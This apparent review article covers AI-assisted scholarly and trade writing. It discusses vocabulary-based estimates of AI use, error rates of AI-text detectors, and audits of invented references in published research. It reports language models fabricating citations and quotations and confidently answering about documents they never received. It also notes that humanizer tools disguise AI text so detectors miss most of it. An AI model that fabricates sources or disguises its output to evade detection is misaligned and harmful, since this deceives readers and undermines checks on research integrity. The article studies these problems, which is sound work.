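# AI-generated scholarly and trade writing: accuracy, attribution, ethics, and the trade-off between speed and quality

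## What is AI-generated writing, and how can anyone tell how much there is?

AI-generated writing is text that a language model wrote, in whole or in part. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on language models. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers and book authors have used such products for tasks ranging from checking spelling to writing whole manuscripts.

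Scholarly publishing is the publication of research in journals, conference proceedings, academic books and preprints (papers posted publicly before peer review). Trade publishing covers books and articles for general readers, including self-published books, which can go on sale without an editor reading them. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Krass puts the number of self-published books in the United States in 2025 at more than 3.5 million, about 85% of all titles that year.

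### Degrees of AI use

Some authors use AI lightly, asking a model to find mistakes and then correcting them by hand. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth mentions a newspaper opinion writer who checks grammar with ChatGPT but does not paste its output back into the draft, so no sentence in the finished piece comes from the model.

In AI-edited text, a person composes the sentences and a model corrects or polishes them. Saad and Ting (2026) say they wrote *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* this way, drafting and revising it themselves and then having Claude Opus 5 edit the prose and grammar throughout. In AI-drafted text, the model composes most of the sentences, even if a person supplied the content. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific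 Writing*, produced such text for an experiment by having models reduce a published abstract to its key points and then write a new abstract from them. In the most extreme case, the model writes the complete draft. Krass describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on sale at Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and who tries to add ten a week.

This scale covers only the wording. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) separates who had the ideas from who wrote the prose, which adds a case the scale leaves out, where a person writes up a model's ideas in their own words.

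Editing seems to be the most common use among researchers, or at least it was in 2024. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) lists a survey of 5,229 researchers from that spring, in which 28% had used a model to edit a paper, 8% to translate one and 8% to write a first draft.

### How a language model writes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The results", for example, "suggest" and "show" might both get a high probability and "sing" almost none. The software then picks a token, usually with some randomness so that it does not always choose the most likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step in this process checks whether the sentence is true, which partly explains the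 errors discussed in the next section.

The loop also leads each model to use certain words unusually often. A single "underscore" in an abstract doesn't prove that a model wrote it, but if a model puts the word into a few more abstracts in every hundred than human authors would, the difference is easy to see across a million abstracts.

### Counting words across a whole literature

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched biomedical abstracts for words that had suddenly become common. They found mostly style words, such as "delves", and concluded from the excess use of these words that language models had processed at least 10% of 2024 abstracts.

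That figure was a floor, and Holzwarth and colleagues have since worked out how to get closer to the true share. Their procedure is easiest to follow for a single word, "these". They fit a straight line to the share of abstracts containing it from 2018 to 2022 and extend the line to December 2025, where it predicts 33%. The actual share was 50%. The gap of 17 points is a first lower bound on AI use. It is too low, because some AI-edited abstracts would have contained "these" anyway. Let q be the observed share, p the predicted one, r the share among AI-assisted texts and β the proportion of texts that are AI-assisted. Then

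q = (1 − β)p + βr, and so β = (q − p) / (r − p).

Nobody can observe r, but it cannot exceed 1, so β is at least (q − p) / (1 − p). For the word "these", the minimum is 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%. A large set of marker words gives a closer estimate than one word, because nearly every AI-assisted text will contain at least one of them, which brings r close to 1. In simulated collections with a known share of AI-assisted text, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true share.

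A variant of the method tries to measure the vocabulary of AI text directly. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the originals and the rewrites. But the estimate depends on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this type that got 35% and 18% for the same computer science abstracts.

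All these estimates rest on a guess about how people would write today if ChatGPT had never appeared. Authors may pick up a model's vocabulary from their reading, which inflates the estimate, or avoid words that have become notorious, which lowers it. "Delve" has been declining in astronomy papers since 2024. Paper length can also distort the estimates. When Saad and Ting applied the presence-or-absence arithmetic to neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift" in full astronomy papers, they got 51% instead of the correct answer, zero. Papers have grown longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word at least once.

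Their own model counts marker words per token. Its benchmark for AI-assisted prose is a set of 392 papers whose authors declared that they had used AI, and it allows for such papers using fewer marker words over time. Assisted papers used these words at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026, so the method will not work indefinitely.

### Running a detector on each document

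An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text, or how much of it. The research organisation Epoch AI says that Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on examples, while GPTZero relies on how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies through the text.

A detector checks a long text piece by piece, so somebody has to decide how many suspicious pieces make it an AI text. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a study of self-published fiction, ran each chapter through Pangram, which divided it into windows and labelled each one. The study classed a book as having substantial AI text if more than 25% of its windows had any label other than "human written". Krass reports that a fifth of the books in the sample passed that threshold. The threshold is a convention, and because a window that a model merely polished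 can count in full, a book can pass it even if a model wrote less than a quarter of its sentences.

Four studies tested how often detectors label text correctly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, paired 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 with counterparts written by four models. The passages ranged from novels to restaurant reviews but included no research papers. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages by 99 published authors. It also had models write new passages, once from a plain prompt and once after giving them five samples of an author's work to imitate. Nakajima and Mizuno used *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* abstracts written before ChatGPT, along with rewrites by 23 model versions. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram, pooled 24 public datasets.

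| Test | Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | AI texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 0% | 1–3% |
| | GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| | Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI, plain prompt | Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Epoch AI, imitated style | Pangram 3.3.2 | (same texts) | 10%; 25% in scientific writing |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram 3.3.2 | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, by model version |
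| Desai and colleagues | Pangram 4.1 | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |

The best detectors now almost never flag ordinary English prose that a person wrote unaided. General chat models have caught up with them. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon, given only a prompt and the text, caught AI-generated writing at the same rate as the detector Pangram and wrongly flagged only one human text. Two years earlier, GPT-4o had scored 55% at distinguishing AI prose from human prose.

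The misses are a bigger problem, and Nakajima and Mizuno give the clearest account of them. They trained their own detectors on a vendor's older models and tested them on each new release. For 18 of 20 releases, the detectors caught at least 85% of the rewrites. They caught only 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. Those were the two models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors. Running all 23 detectors together caught nearly everything but also flagged one in eight human abstracts. Muse-Glimmer is also the model behind the 79.8% in the table. Pangram retired the version they tested in September 2026, so that figure is best read as a warning that detectors may miss text from the next unfamiliar model.

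When AI has edited a text, it is unclear what counts as a detection error. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the results for abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% for those from 2023–25; GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited older abstracts. Karr and colleagues see a risk that authors will be punished for permitted help. But their prompt asked for a rewrite, not just corrected grammar, so much of the wording was probably the model's. The flags therefore seem mostly right about the wording, but they are not evidence of who did the research.

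Their finding about disguised text is harder to dispute. Both detectors missed more than 96% of the AI text after it was run through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" program that disguises such text. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram largely robust against a different humanizer. An author who openly uses AI to polish a paper may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who disguises AI text to deceive.

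*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram gave very few false "AI" labels to real application essays from before ChatGPT, but many more essays were falsely flagged when "mixed" labels counted as AI use, so mixed verdicts need particular care. Verdicts can also change between runs. Requarth describes three newspaper opinion pieces that each got a different Pangram result on a second run from the one in a research database.

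A 2023 study found that several popular detectors unfairly flagged people writing in a second language, and these writers have been the main concern since. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin replied that its own product showed a gap between these and other writers only in texts under 300 words. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) drew on 135,389 manuscripts by second-language writers, before and after correction by a human editor, from an editing firm that employs one of the three researchers. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, 13 freely available detectors had false-flag rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Human editing alone raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and cut another's from 17% to 8%. The study did not test commercial detectors, so it is unclear how far they share this problem.

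Authors who write in their own language and have a model translate their work are even worse off, because Pangram 4.1's documentation puts AI translations outside its scope, as *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes. Detectors also miss more AI text in other languages than in English. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Pangram 4 caught about 71% of the AI text in non-English benchmarks.

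### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flag is right depends on the share of submissions that are AI-drafted as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-drafted texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, and an editor runs it on 1,000 submissions. If 200 are AI-drafted, it flags 190 of those and 8 of the 800 human texts, so 96% of the flags are right. If only 10 are AI-drafted, it flags nine or ten of those and about ten of the 990 human texts, so about half the flags are wrong.

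At a false-flag rate of 1 in 5,000, as in the abstracts test, about 98% of flags would be right even in the second pile. But that rate holds for polished English abstracts, and an editor seldom knows the rate for a particular writer. University of Florida (2026) quotes its own researchers' conclusion that commercial detectors are "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts".

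When a detector misses AI-generated papers, surveys that rely on it underestimate how many there are. If a model wrote 200 of 1,000 papers and the detector misses four in five of them, the survey's estimate will be 4% when the true share is 20%.

### How much research writing involves AI

The most recent large estimates come from word counts. Holzwarth and colleagues find traces of AI in 19% of biomedical papers from 2023, 52% from 2024 and 77% from 2025, and in 89% from December 2025 alone. For astronomy, Saad and Ting estimate 20% in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026. Their 2025 figure could be as high as 80% under other assumptions about how vocabulary would have changed without AI, and it is at least 36% in every variant of their analysis.

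The biomedical figures for whole papers use the same presence-or-absence count that gave wrong results on long astronomy papers. But Holzwarth and colleagues also measured random 255-word passages, where paper length cannot affect the result. In December 2025, 68% of passages from Discussion sections showed traces of AI use, compared with 32% from Methods sections. A paper is AI-assisted if any passage in it is, so about two-thirds is a reasonable minimum for the share of biomedical papers that were AI-assisted at that date.

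The share may be lower in other fields. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates it at 27% of abstracts in that field for 2025, or 19% by a stricter count. The rate in construction journals was more than twice that in geotechnical ones. In biomedicine, the 2025 share was much lower for countries where most people speak English natively (37%) than for the rest (72%). It was 28% for the United Kingdom and 85% for South Korea.

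All these figures include papers whose authors used a model only to check one section's grammar. Almost all the astronomers who declared AI use said they used it for grammar, clarity or language editing, and word counts cannot distinguish such papers from AI-drafted ones. Detector screening gives a rough idea of heavier use at a single venue. In 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran the detector Pangram on every submission to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. It rejected 178 submissions without review, or 18.4% of the track according to Nakajima and Mizuno.

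## Why do language models invent facts and references, and how often do they still do it?

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Researchers have measured invented references, which are citations to works that don't exist, more than any other kind, because anyone with access to the right databases can check them. In 2023, the free version of ChatGPT invented more than half of the references it supplied. The best models of late 2026 rarely invent one when given the same request. Several tests published in 2026 still show high rates, mostly for older or smaller models and for prompts that push a model to fill a list. Researchers know much less about how often a model cites a real work for a claim that isn't in it.

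### How a model makes up a reference

Suppose someone asks a model without web search for a paper on sleep and memory in teenagers. The model has no catalogue to consult, so it generates a reference piece by piece, with each piece likely given the ones before it. If a paper on the subject is famous, its reference appeared so often in the training text that the model may reproduce it word for word. If no such paper exists, the same process can still produce a surname common in sleep research, a title containing "adolescents" and "consolidation", a journal that publishes such work, a recent year and a volume number of about the right size. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same account for computer science and adds that references follow such a rigid format that a model can easily make a false one look authentic.

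Some parts of a reference are harder to guess than others. A title follows largely from the topic, but a DOI, the identifier a publisher assigns to an article, is close to arbitrary, so a model needs to have memorised it or to look it up. This fits the errors that *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* reports in GPT-4o's references to real articles, where 36.2% of the DOIs were wrong but only 14.9% of the author lists were.

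Xu and colleagues found other signs that real references come from memory and false ones from guesswork. They had 13 models list references in 40 areas of computer science. The references that recurred most often were to famous real papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, an image-analysis network. When the researchers repeated a request, real references came back more consistently than invented ones. The share of references that were invented rose with the publication year given, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, a year that the models' training data barely covered.

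A model could answer that it knows of no suitable paper, but training can discourage that answer. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Training that rewards high scores will therefore favour the guess. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and "I don't know" would score better.

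Commercial pressure may also encourage models to invent answers. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, argues that developers tolerate made-up answers because users notice and criticise refusals, whereas an invented answer looks like success. The article cites an OpenAI test in which o3, a model from 2025, answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. Newer models are trained more to say when they cannot answer, though Hetzscholdt calls the results uneven between versions.

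### Wrong details, unsupported citations and false quotations

Many faulty references point to real works. The detection company GPTZero found one in a NeurIPS paper. The reference had a real article's title, but it listed the authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" and its identifier led to a different article. In a statement to Fortune (2026), the NeurIPS board suggested that such errors can happen innocently when an author gives a model a partial description of a work and asks for a formatted reference, and the model fills in the missing details. In that case the citing author may well have read the right paper, and a reader can probably still find it from the title.

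An unsupported citation does more damage. The work exists and every detail in the citation may be correct, but the work does not say what the text claims. A database lookup will not expose the problem, so somebody has to read the source. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, describe the legal version, in which a brief cites a real case for a proposition it does not support. They count this separately from a wrong page reference, where the case is right but the cited page does not contain the passage.

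False quotations can be attributed to a real source or an invented one. Some court filings quote words that do not appear in the case they cite. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that the news site News-USA Today had quoted five experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, within two months. None of the five exists. Techdirt blames automated news writing, although a person could also have made them up.

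The hardest error to identify is overgeneralisation, where a text stretches a real result beyond what the researchers tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example "Large language models achieve 68%", which turns a score that particular models got on a particular date into a claim about all models now. People also make this mistake without AI. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, points to a journal article from April 2026 that reported doctoral students outperforming "generative AI" on some types of exam question, though it had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. None of the error rates below measures how often AI-drafted text overgeneralises.

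### What web search fixes

When a model has web search, the software runs a query and adds the results to the text the model is working from. These results give the model real titles and authors, so it has less need to guess. It can still copy the details wrongly or cite a real source that does not support the claim.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) measured the copying errors in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They gave three models the titles and authors of 931 real papers in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, switched on each company's own search tool and asked for a formatted reference. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the references had every field right. That share rose to 78.3% when the models corrected their entries against library records. Some references had a single wrong field, such as a page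 number. In others the author, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests that the model had described a different paper.

Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory even when they could search. Part of the gap probably arose because search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for 2025 papers to 34.6% for 2026 papers, and memory cannot explain that drop because the model's training data ended before either year.

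The accuracy of a tool's references also depends on what it searches. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan, 2024) tested six chatbots by requesting ten references on each of ten medical questions and scoring the errors, with higher scores for worse references. Elicit and SciSpace, which search academic papers, scored 1. ChatGPT-3.5 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot both scored 11, even though Bing could search the web. These products have changed a great deal since, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

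Few studies have measured how often cited sources fail to support the claims attached to them. Aljamaan's test came close by checking whether each reference was relevant to the request. Of 500 references, 61.6% were irrelevant and 33.8% had a faulty title, so even then relevance was a bigger problem than existence. *How Accurate Are Large Language Models at Citing Medical Literature?* summarises a study by Wu and colleagues, who used more than 1,000 clinical questions and answers and found that even the best models backed only about half of their medical claims with valid citations.

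The closest measurement from 2026 is *HalluHard*, a set of 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, in which an early mistake can carry over into later answers. An automated judge reads the full text of the sources a model cites, so it can catch a real source that does not support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. These figures are not comparable with rates of invented references, because they also count unsupported claims, and the researchers deliberately chose hard questions. Still, search only about halved the errors of a model that was among the best available at the end of 2025. No test described here gives a separate rate of unsupported citations for the models of late 2026, which is the figure an author who drafts with search would most need.

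### From 55% to almost none

The best-known figures on invented references come from Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, then searched databases and websites for each of the 636 works cited in the 84 reviews. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 18%.

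Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiment in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published in November, as part of a test of 50 widely cited findings about language models. They used 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same set-up on every model and fitted a trend line to the results by release date. They called a finding "expired" if the line had dropped to a fifth of the original effect or less by September 30, 2026. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, including the one about invented citations, and another 17 had weakened.

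"Expired" is a loose standard here, since a model could meet it and still invent 11% of its citations (a fifth of 55%), which is too many for reliable research. Queen and Zou's case study on references provides stronger evidence. They sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invented citations, though some models still do. Turner interprets the results as showing that the leading models' rate is at or close to zero. Because the prompts were the same as in 2023, the improvement must come from the models or the software around them, not from an easier task.

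In the same project, hallucinations in niche fields and invented names of software packages had declined but not disappeared, which is a reason for caution about unusual topics.

### Why some tests still find high rates

Three other tests counted invented references in different tasks. Xu and colleagues compared the title of each reference with databases and web search results and counted the reference as invalid if they found no close match. They checked 400 of these verdicts by hand and confirmed 392. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that the default version of ChatGPT-5 supplied for questions based on orthopaedic guidelines. Liu and colleagues gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations against legal databases.

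| Test | Model | Task | Citations invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | Short literature reviews | 55% |
| | GPT-4 | | 18% |
| Queen and Zou | GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Same prompts as above | Rare |
| *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | ChatGPT-5 | Orthopaedic guidelines | 7.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Legal drafting | 6.6% |
| Xu and colleagues | DeepSeek V3.1 | Fixed number of computer science references | 14% |
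| | Claude Sonnet 4 | | 22% |
| | GPT-5 | | 51% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | | 59% |
| | Hunyuan-A13B | | 95% |

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the models the researchers tested. Xu and colleagues published in February 2026, but their models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, and several were small. This delay is normal. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) looked at 732 comparative evaluations of language models from 2026 and found that 69% had tested models at least a year old. A study's results therefore may not apply to the models available when it was published, and a high rate in a 2026 paper does not contradict Queen and Zou.

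A newer model is not always more accurate. In the legal test, the early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 did significantly worse than those GPT-4o models. These were free versions, and people who represent themselves in court, students and many self-published authors may use nothing else. Liu and colleagues also noticed that newer models put more citations in each document and drew on less familiar cases, so checking a document can take more work even if the error rate stays the same.

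In the table, GPT-5 invented 7% of references in one test and 51% in another, so the model alone cannot explain the difference. The prompts also differed greatly. Xu and colleagues demanded exactly 10, 20 or 30 references, told the model not to return an empty list and allowed no other text. A model that had memorised only six suitable papers could comply only by inventing the rest. When the topic was artificial intelligence, every reference from Grok 4 was invalid, mostly because the model had recombined pieces of the example papers in the prompt. The test shows what happens when a model cannot decline. That may be realistic for automated software that needs a full list, but it is a poor guide to what an author gets from an ordinary question.

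Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, varying how strictly the prompts required citations. Stricter requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, while prompts without such requirements more often led to unsupported claims. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few documents, but its direction is plausible. Instructors or editors who insist on a citation for every sentence may get more invented references from authors who rely on a model, but asking for no citations may leave them with claims they can't trace.

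Tests also differ in what they count as a failure. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), models supplied citations for passages from published papers, and between 39.5% and 81.9% of the citations, depending on the model, matched a record in the Dimensions database. Some of the rest may be real, since a database can lack a real work or fail to match a garbled title. In the orthopaedic test, ChatGPT-5 invented only 7.1% of its references, but more than half had at least one missing or wrong detail. A headline that combines invented references with flawed ones will be alarming whatever the proportion of each. Petrova (2025) combined them when reporting the GPT-4o study on mental health, in *Study finds nearly two-thirds of AI-generated citations are fabricated or contain errors*.

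The field can matter as much as the model. The 13 models in the computer science test invented an average of 29% of their references in computation and language, the field that produces language models, and 80% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 invented 1.6% in computation and language and 97.2% in digital libraries. Petrova describes a similar pattern for GPT-4o, which made more citation errors on less familiar or highly specialised topics. This would be expected if accuracy depends on how often a reference appeared in the training text. A historian of a small region or a specialist in a rare disease is therefore likely to get more invented references than an average rate suggests, at least from a model without good search.

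Search halved the hallucination rate in *HalluHard*, but Xu and colleagues found almost no change on average (52.7% without search and 54.8% with it), and GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. However, they turned on step-by-step reasoning along with search, and they used the models through another company's service, whose search setting may not work like the search in the models' own apps. Their result is therefore weak evidence against search, but it shows that an author cannot assume a tool looked anything up just because a search option was on.

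*Can researchers stop AI making up citations?* (2025), Information for Practice's summary of a *Nature* news item, states that hallucinations are inevitable because of how language models work. That may be true, but it does not set a minimum rate, and one invented reference in ten thousand would be a far smaller problem for authors than one in ten.

### What a small error rate means for a whole paper

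Even a low rate adds up over a long reference list. If a model invents each reference with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a list of n references contains at least one invention is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model invents 1% of its references, the chance that a paper with 40 references contains at least one invention is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. At 0.1% the chance is about 4%, and at the 7.1% found in the orthopaedic test it is about 95%. To keep the chance below 1% per paper, a model could invent no more than about one reference in 4,000. A test with a few hundred citations cannot distinguish such a model from one that is ten times worse, because both would probably produce no inventions.

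Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since they cluster in obscure topics. Suppose the average rate is again 1%, but all the invented references are in the 5% of papers on the most obscure subjects, where the model invents one reference in five. Then only about 5% of papers contain an invented reference, instead of 33%, but each of those papers has about eight. The few authors affected may have seen the same model make no errors on better-known subjects.

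All these figures apply to reference lists that nobody has checked. Asking a model to check a bare reference is unreliable. When Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, the models judged 38% of them correctly on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the legal study, GPT-5 could search case databases repeatedly before answering, and it caught every non-existent case. But it caught only 18.2% of the wrong page references, because free databases often omit the official page numbers.

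## How many published papers cite works that do not exist?

At least one or two in every hundred research papers published in 2025 probably cite a work that does not exist. Most of these papers contain only one or two invented references among dozens of real ones, so the share of all references that are invented is far smaller. Both shares began to climb steeply in mid-2024. Estimates of both vary widely, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

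### An estimate from 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. arXiv holds preprints in physics, mathematics and computer science, bioRxiv holds preprints in biology, and SSRN holds working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles, and they sampled one in ten of these.

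The audit used software to look up each title in two large research indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then discarded entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles more accurately cut it to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search found some of the rest.

Many unmatched titles belong to real works, because databases lack some journals and software misreads some references. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the rise above it. This method estimates how many references are invented but cannot identify which ones. Suppose, in round numbers, that 1.2% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.6% had none in August 2025. The estimated share of invented references would be 0.4%, and an unmatched reference from that August would have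 a one-in-four chance of being invented.

The actual estimates for August 2025 were:

| Collection | Share of references invented | Invented references that month | Last authors' papers up to 2022, compared with similar papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62.1% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 62.6% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73.2% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27.4% fewer |

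Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections for all of 2025. The estimate is less exact than it looks because they assumed that the trend up to August continued to December, and because nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they had read only a tenth of the papers.

The estimate could be too high if authors now cite more real sources that are hard to match, such as software pages or week-old preprints, than they did in 2022. But the method also misses fake references that combine a real title with made-up authors, and those whose titles appear in Google Scholar only because several papers have cited them. Zhao and colleagues call their figure conservative, which is probably right if the normal failure rate has stayed roughly constant.

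The fake references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half the list unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the rises were 1.4 and 0.02 points. The worst papers increased more on SSRN, where the rises were 7.4 and 2.0 points. Many authors probably accept a batch of references suggested by a model and fail to notice that one is false. A handful of wholly machine-generated manuscripts cannot account for most of the increase.

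### Who cites invented works, and who gets the credit

To profile the authors, Zhao and colleagues compared papers that had unmatched references with others from the same field and period. They could not tell which unmatched references were fake, so they gave each one two weights, one for invention and one for an ordinary failure to match. In the example above, an unmatched reference from August 2025 would count as one-quarter invented and three-quarters ordinary failure. They then ran a regression on both weights to estimate which traits go with the invented part.

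Inexperience is the trait most clearly linked to citing works that do not exist, as the last column of the table shows. Solo authors and small teams also had higher rates of such citations than large teams. Newcomers know the literature less well, so they are less likely to recognise a false title, and a solo author has no colleague to spot it. By 2025 the less experienced authors had largely caught up in output, which had roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN relative to the comparison group.

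The names in invented references are often invented too. They were 22.2% less likely than names in real references to match an existing researcher. The researchers they did match had, on average, 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. This is what one would expect if a model fills in the names that appear most often with a topic in its training data.

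Some researchers discover false references to their work by accident. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature by Naddaf and Quill (2026), describes how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned from Google Scholar that a dental journal had cited him. The reference resembled a preprint he had posted in 2021, but it named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his preprint.

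The real references in the affected papers also favoured productive and highly cited researchers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models are shifting credit toward prominent scholars far more than the fake references alone would suggest. Their evidence for this is weaker, since inexperienced authors may cite well-known researchers whether or not they use AI.

### What gets past moderators and journals

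arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, but they do not systematically check references. In the manuscripts they rejected, the estimated share of invented references reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. They were therefore turning away many of the worst cases without looking for them. Even so, Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through.

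Journals seem to do little better at removing invented references from the papers they accept. Zhao and colleagues traced the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The most influential tenth of biomedical journals had markedly lower rates of invented references and the least influential tenth had markedly higher ones, but there was no clear trend in between.

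The 85.3% figure excludes preprints that no journal published. Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, said she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Journals may therefore stop many fake references by rejecting whole papers, but rarely remove them from papers they accept.

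### A count from biomedicine

In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a count by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues, covering about 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. Topaz's team checked whether each reference's DOI or PubMed number belonged to the work the reference described. If it didn't, they searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A language model helped screen out shortened titles and other harmless discrepancies, and people checked a sample of the results. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares this method with that of Zhao and colleagues.

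Researchers checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference. The rate rose to one in 458 during 2025, and by early 2026 (the count covers the first seven weeks) it had reached one in 277.

That is a tenfold rise, but news reports of the audit give a twelvefold one. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* shows that the larger figure counts invented references per 10,000 papers. There were about 4 in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. A urology paper in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fake, for example, adds one to the count of affected papers but 18 to the count of invented references. The count of references rose faster because the average number of fakes per affected paper increased from slightly more than one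 to about 1.6.

Such extreme papers are rare. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, probably in part because review articles have longer reference lists and the rate is per paper.

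### Why the two audits disagree

The audits give very different rates per reference. At the end of 2025, Topaz's team found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. It checked about 39 references per paper, so that is one invented reference in every 7,700. Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate of one in 370 for PubMed Central in August 2025, about 20 times as high. Their total for that month alone is higher than the number Topaz's team found in three years.

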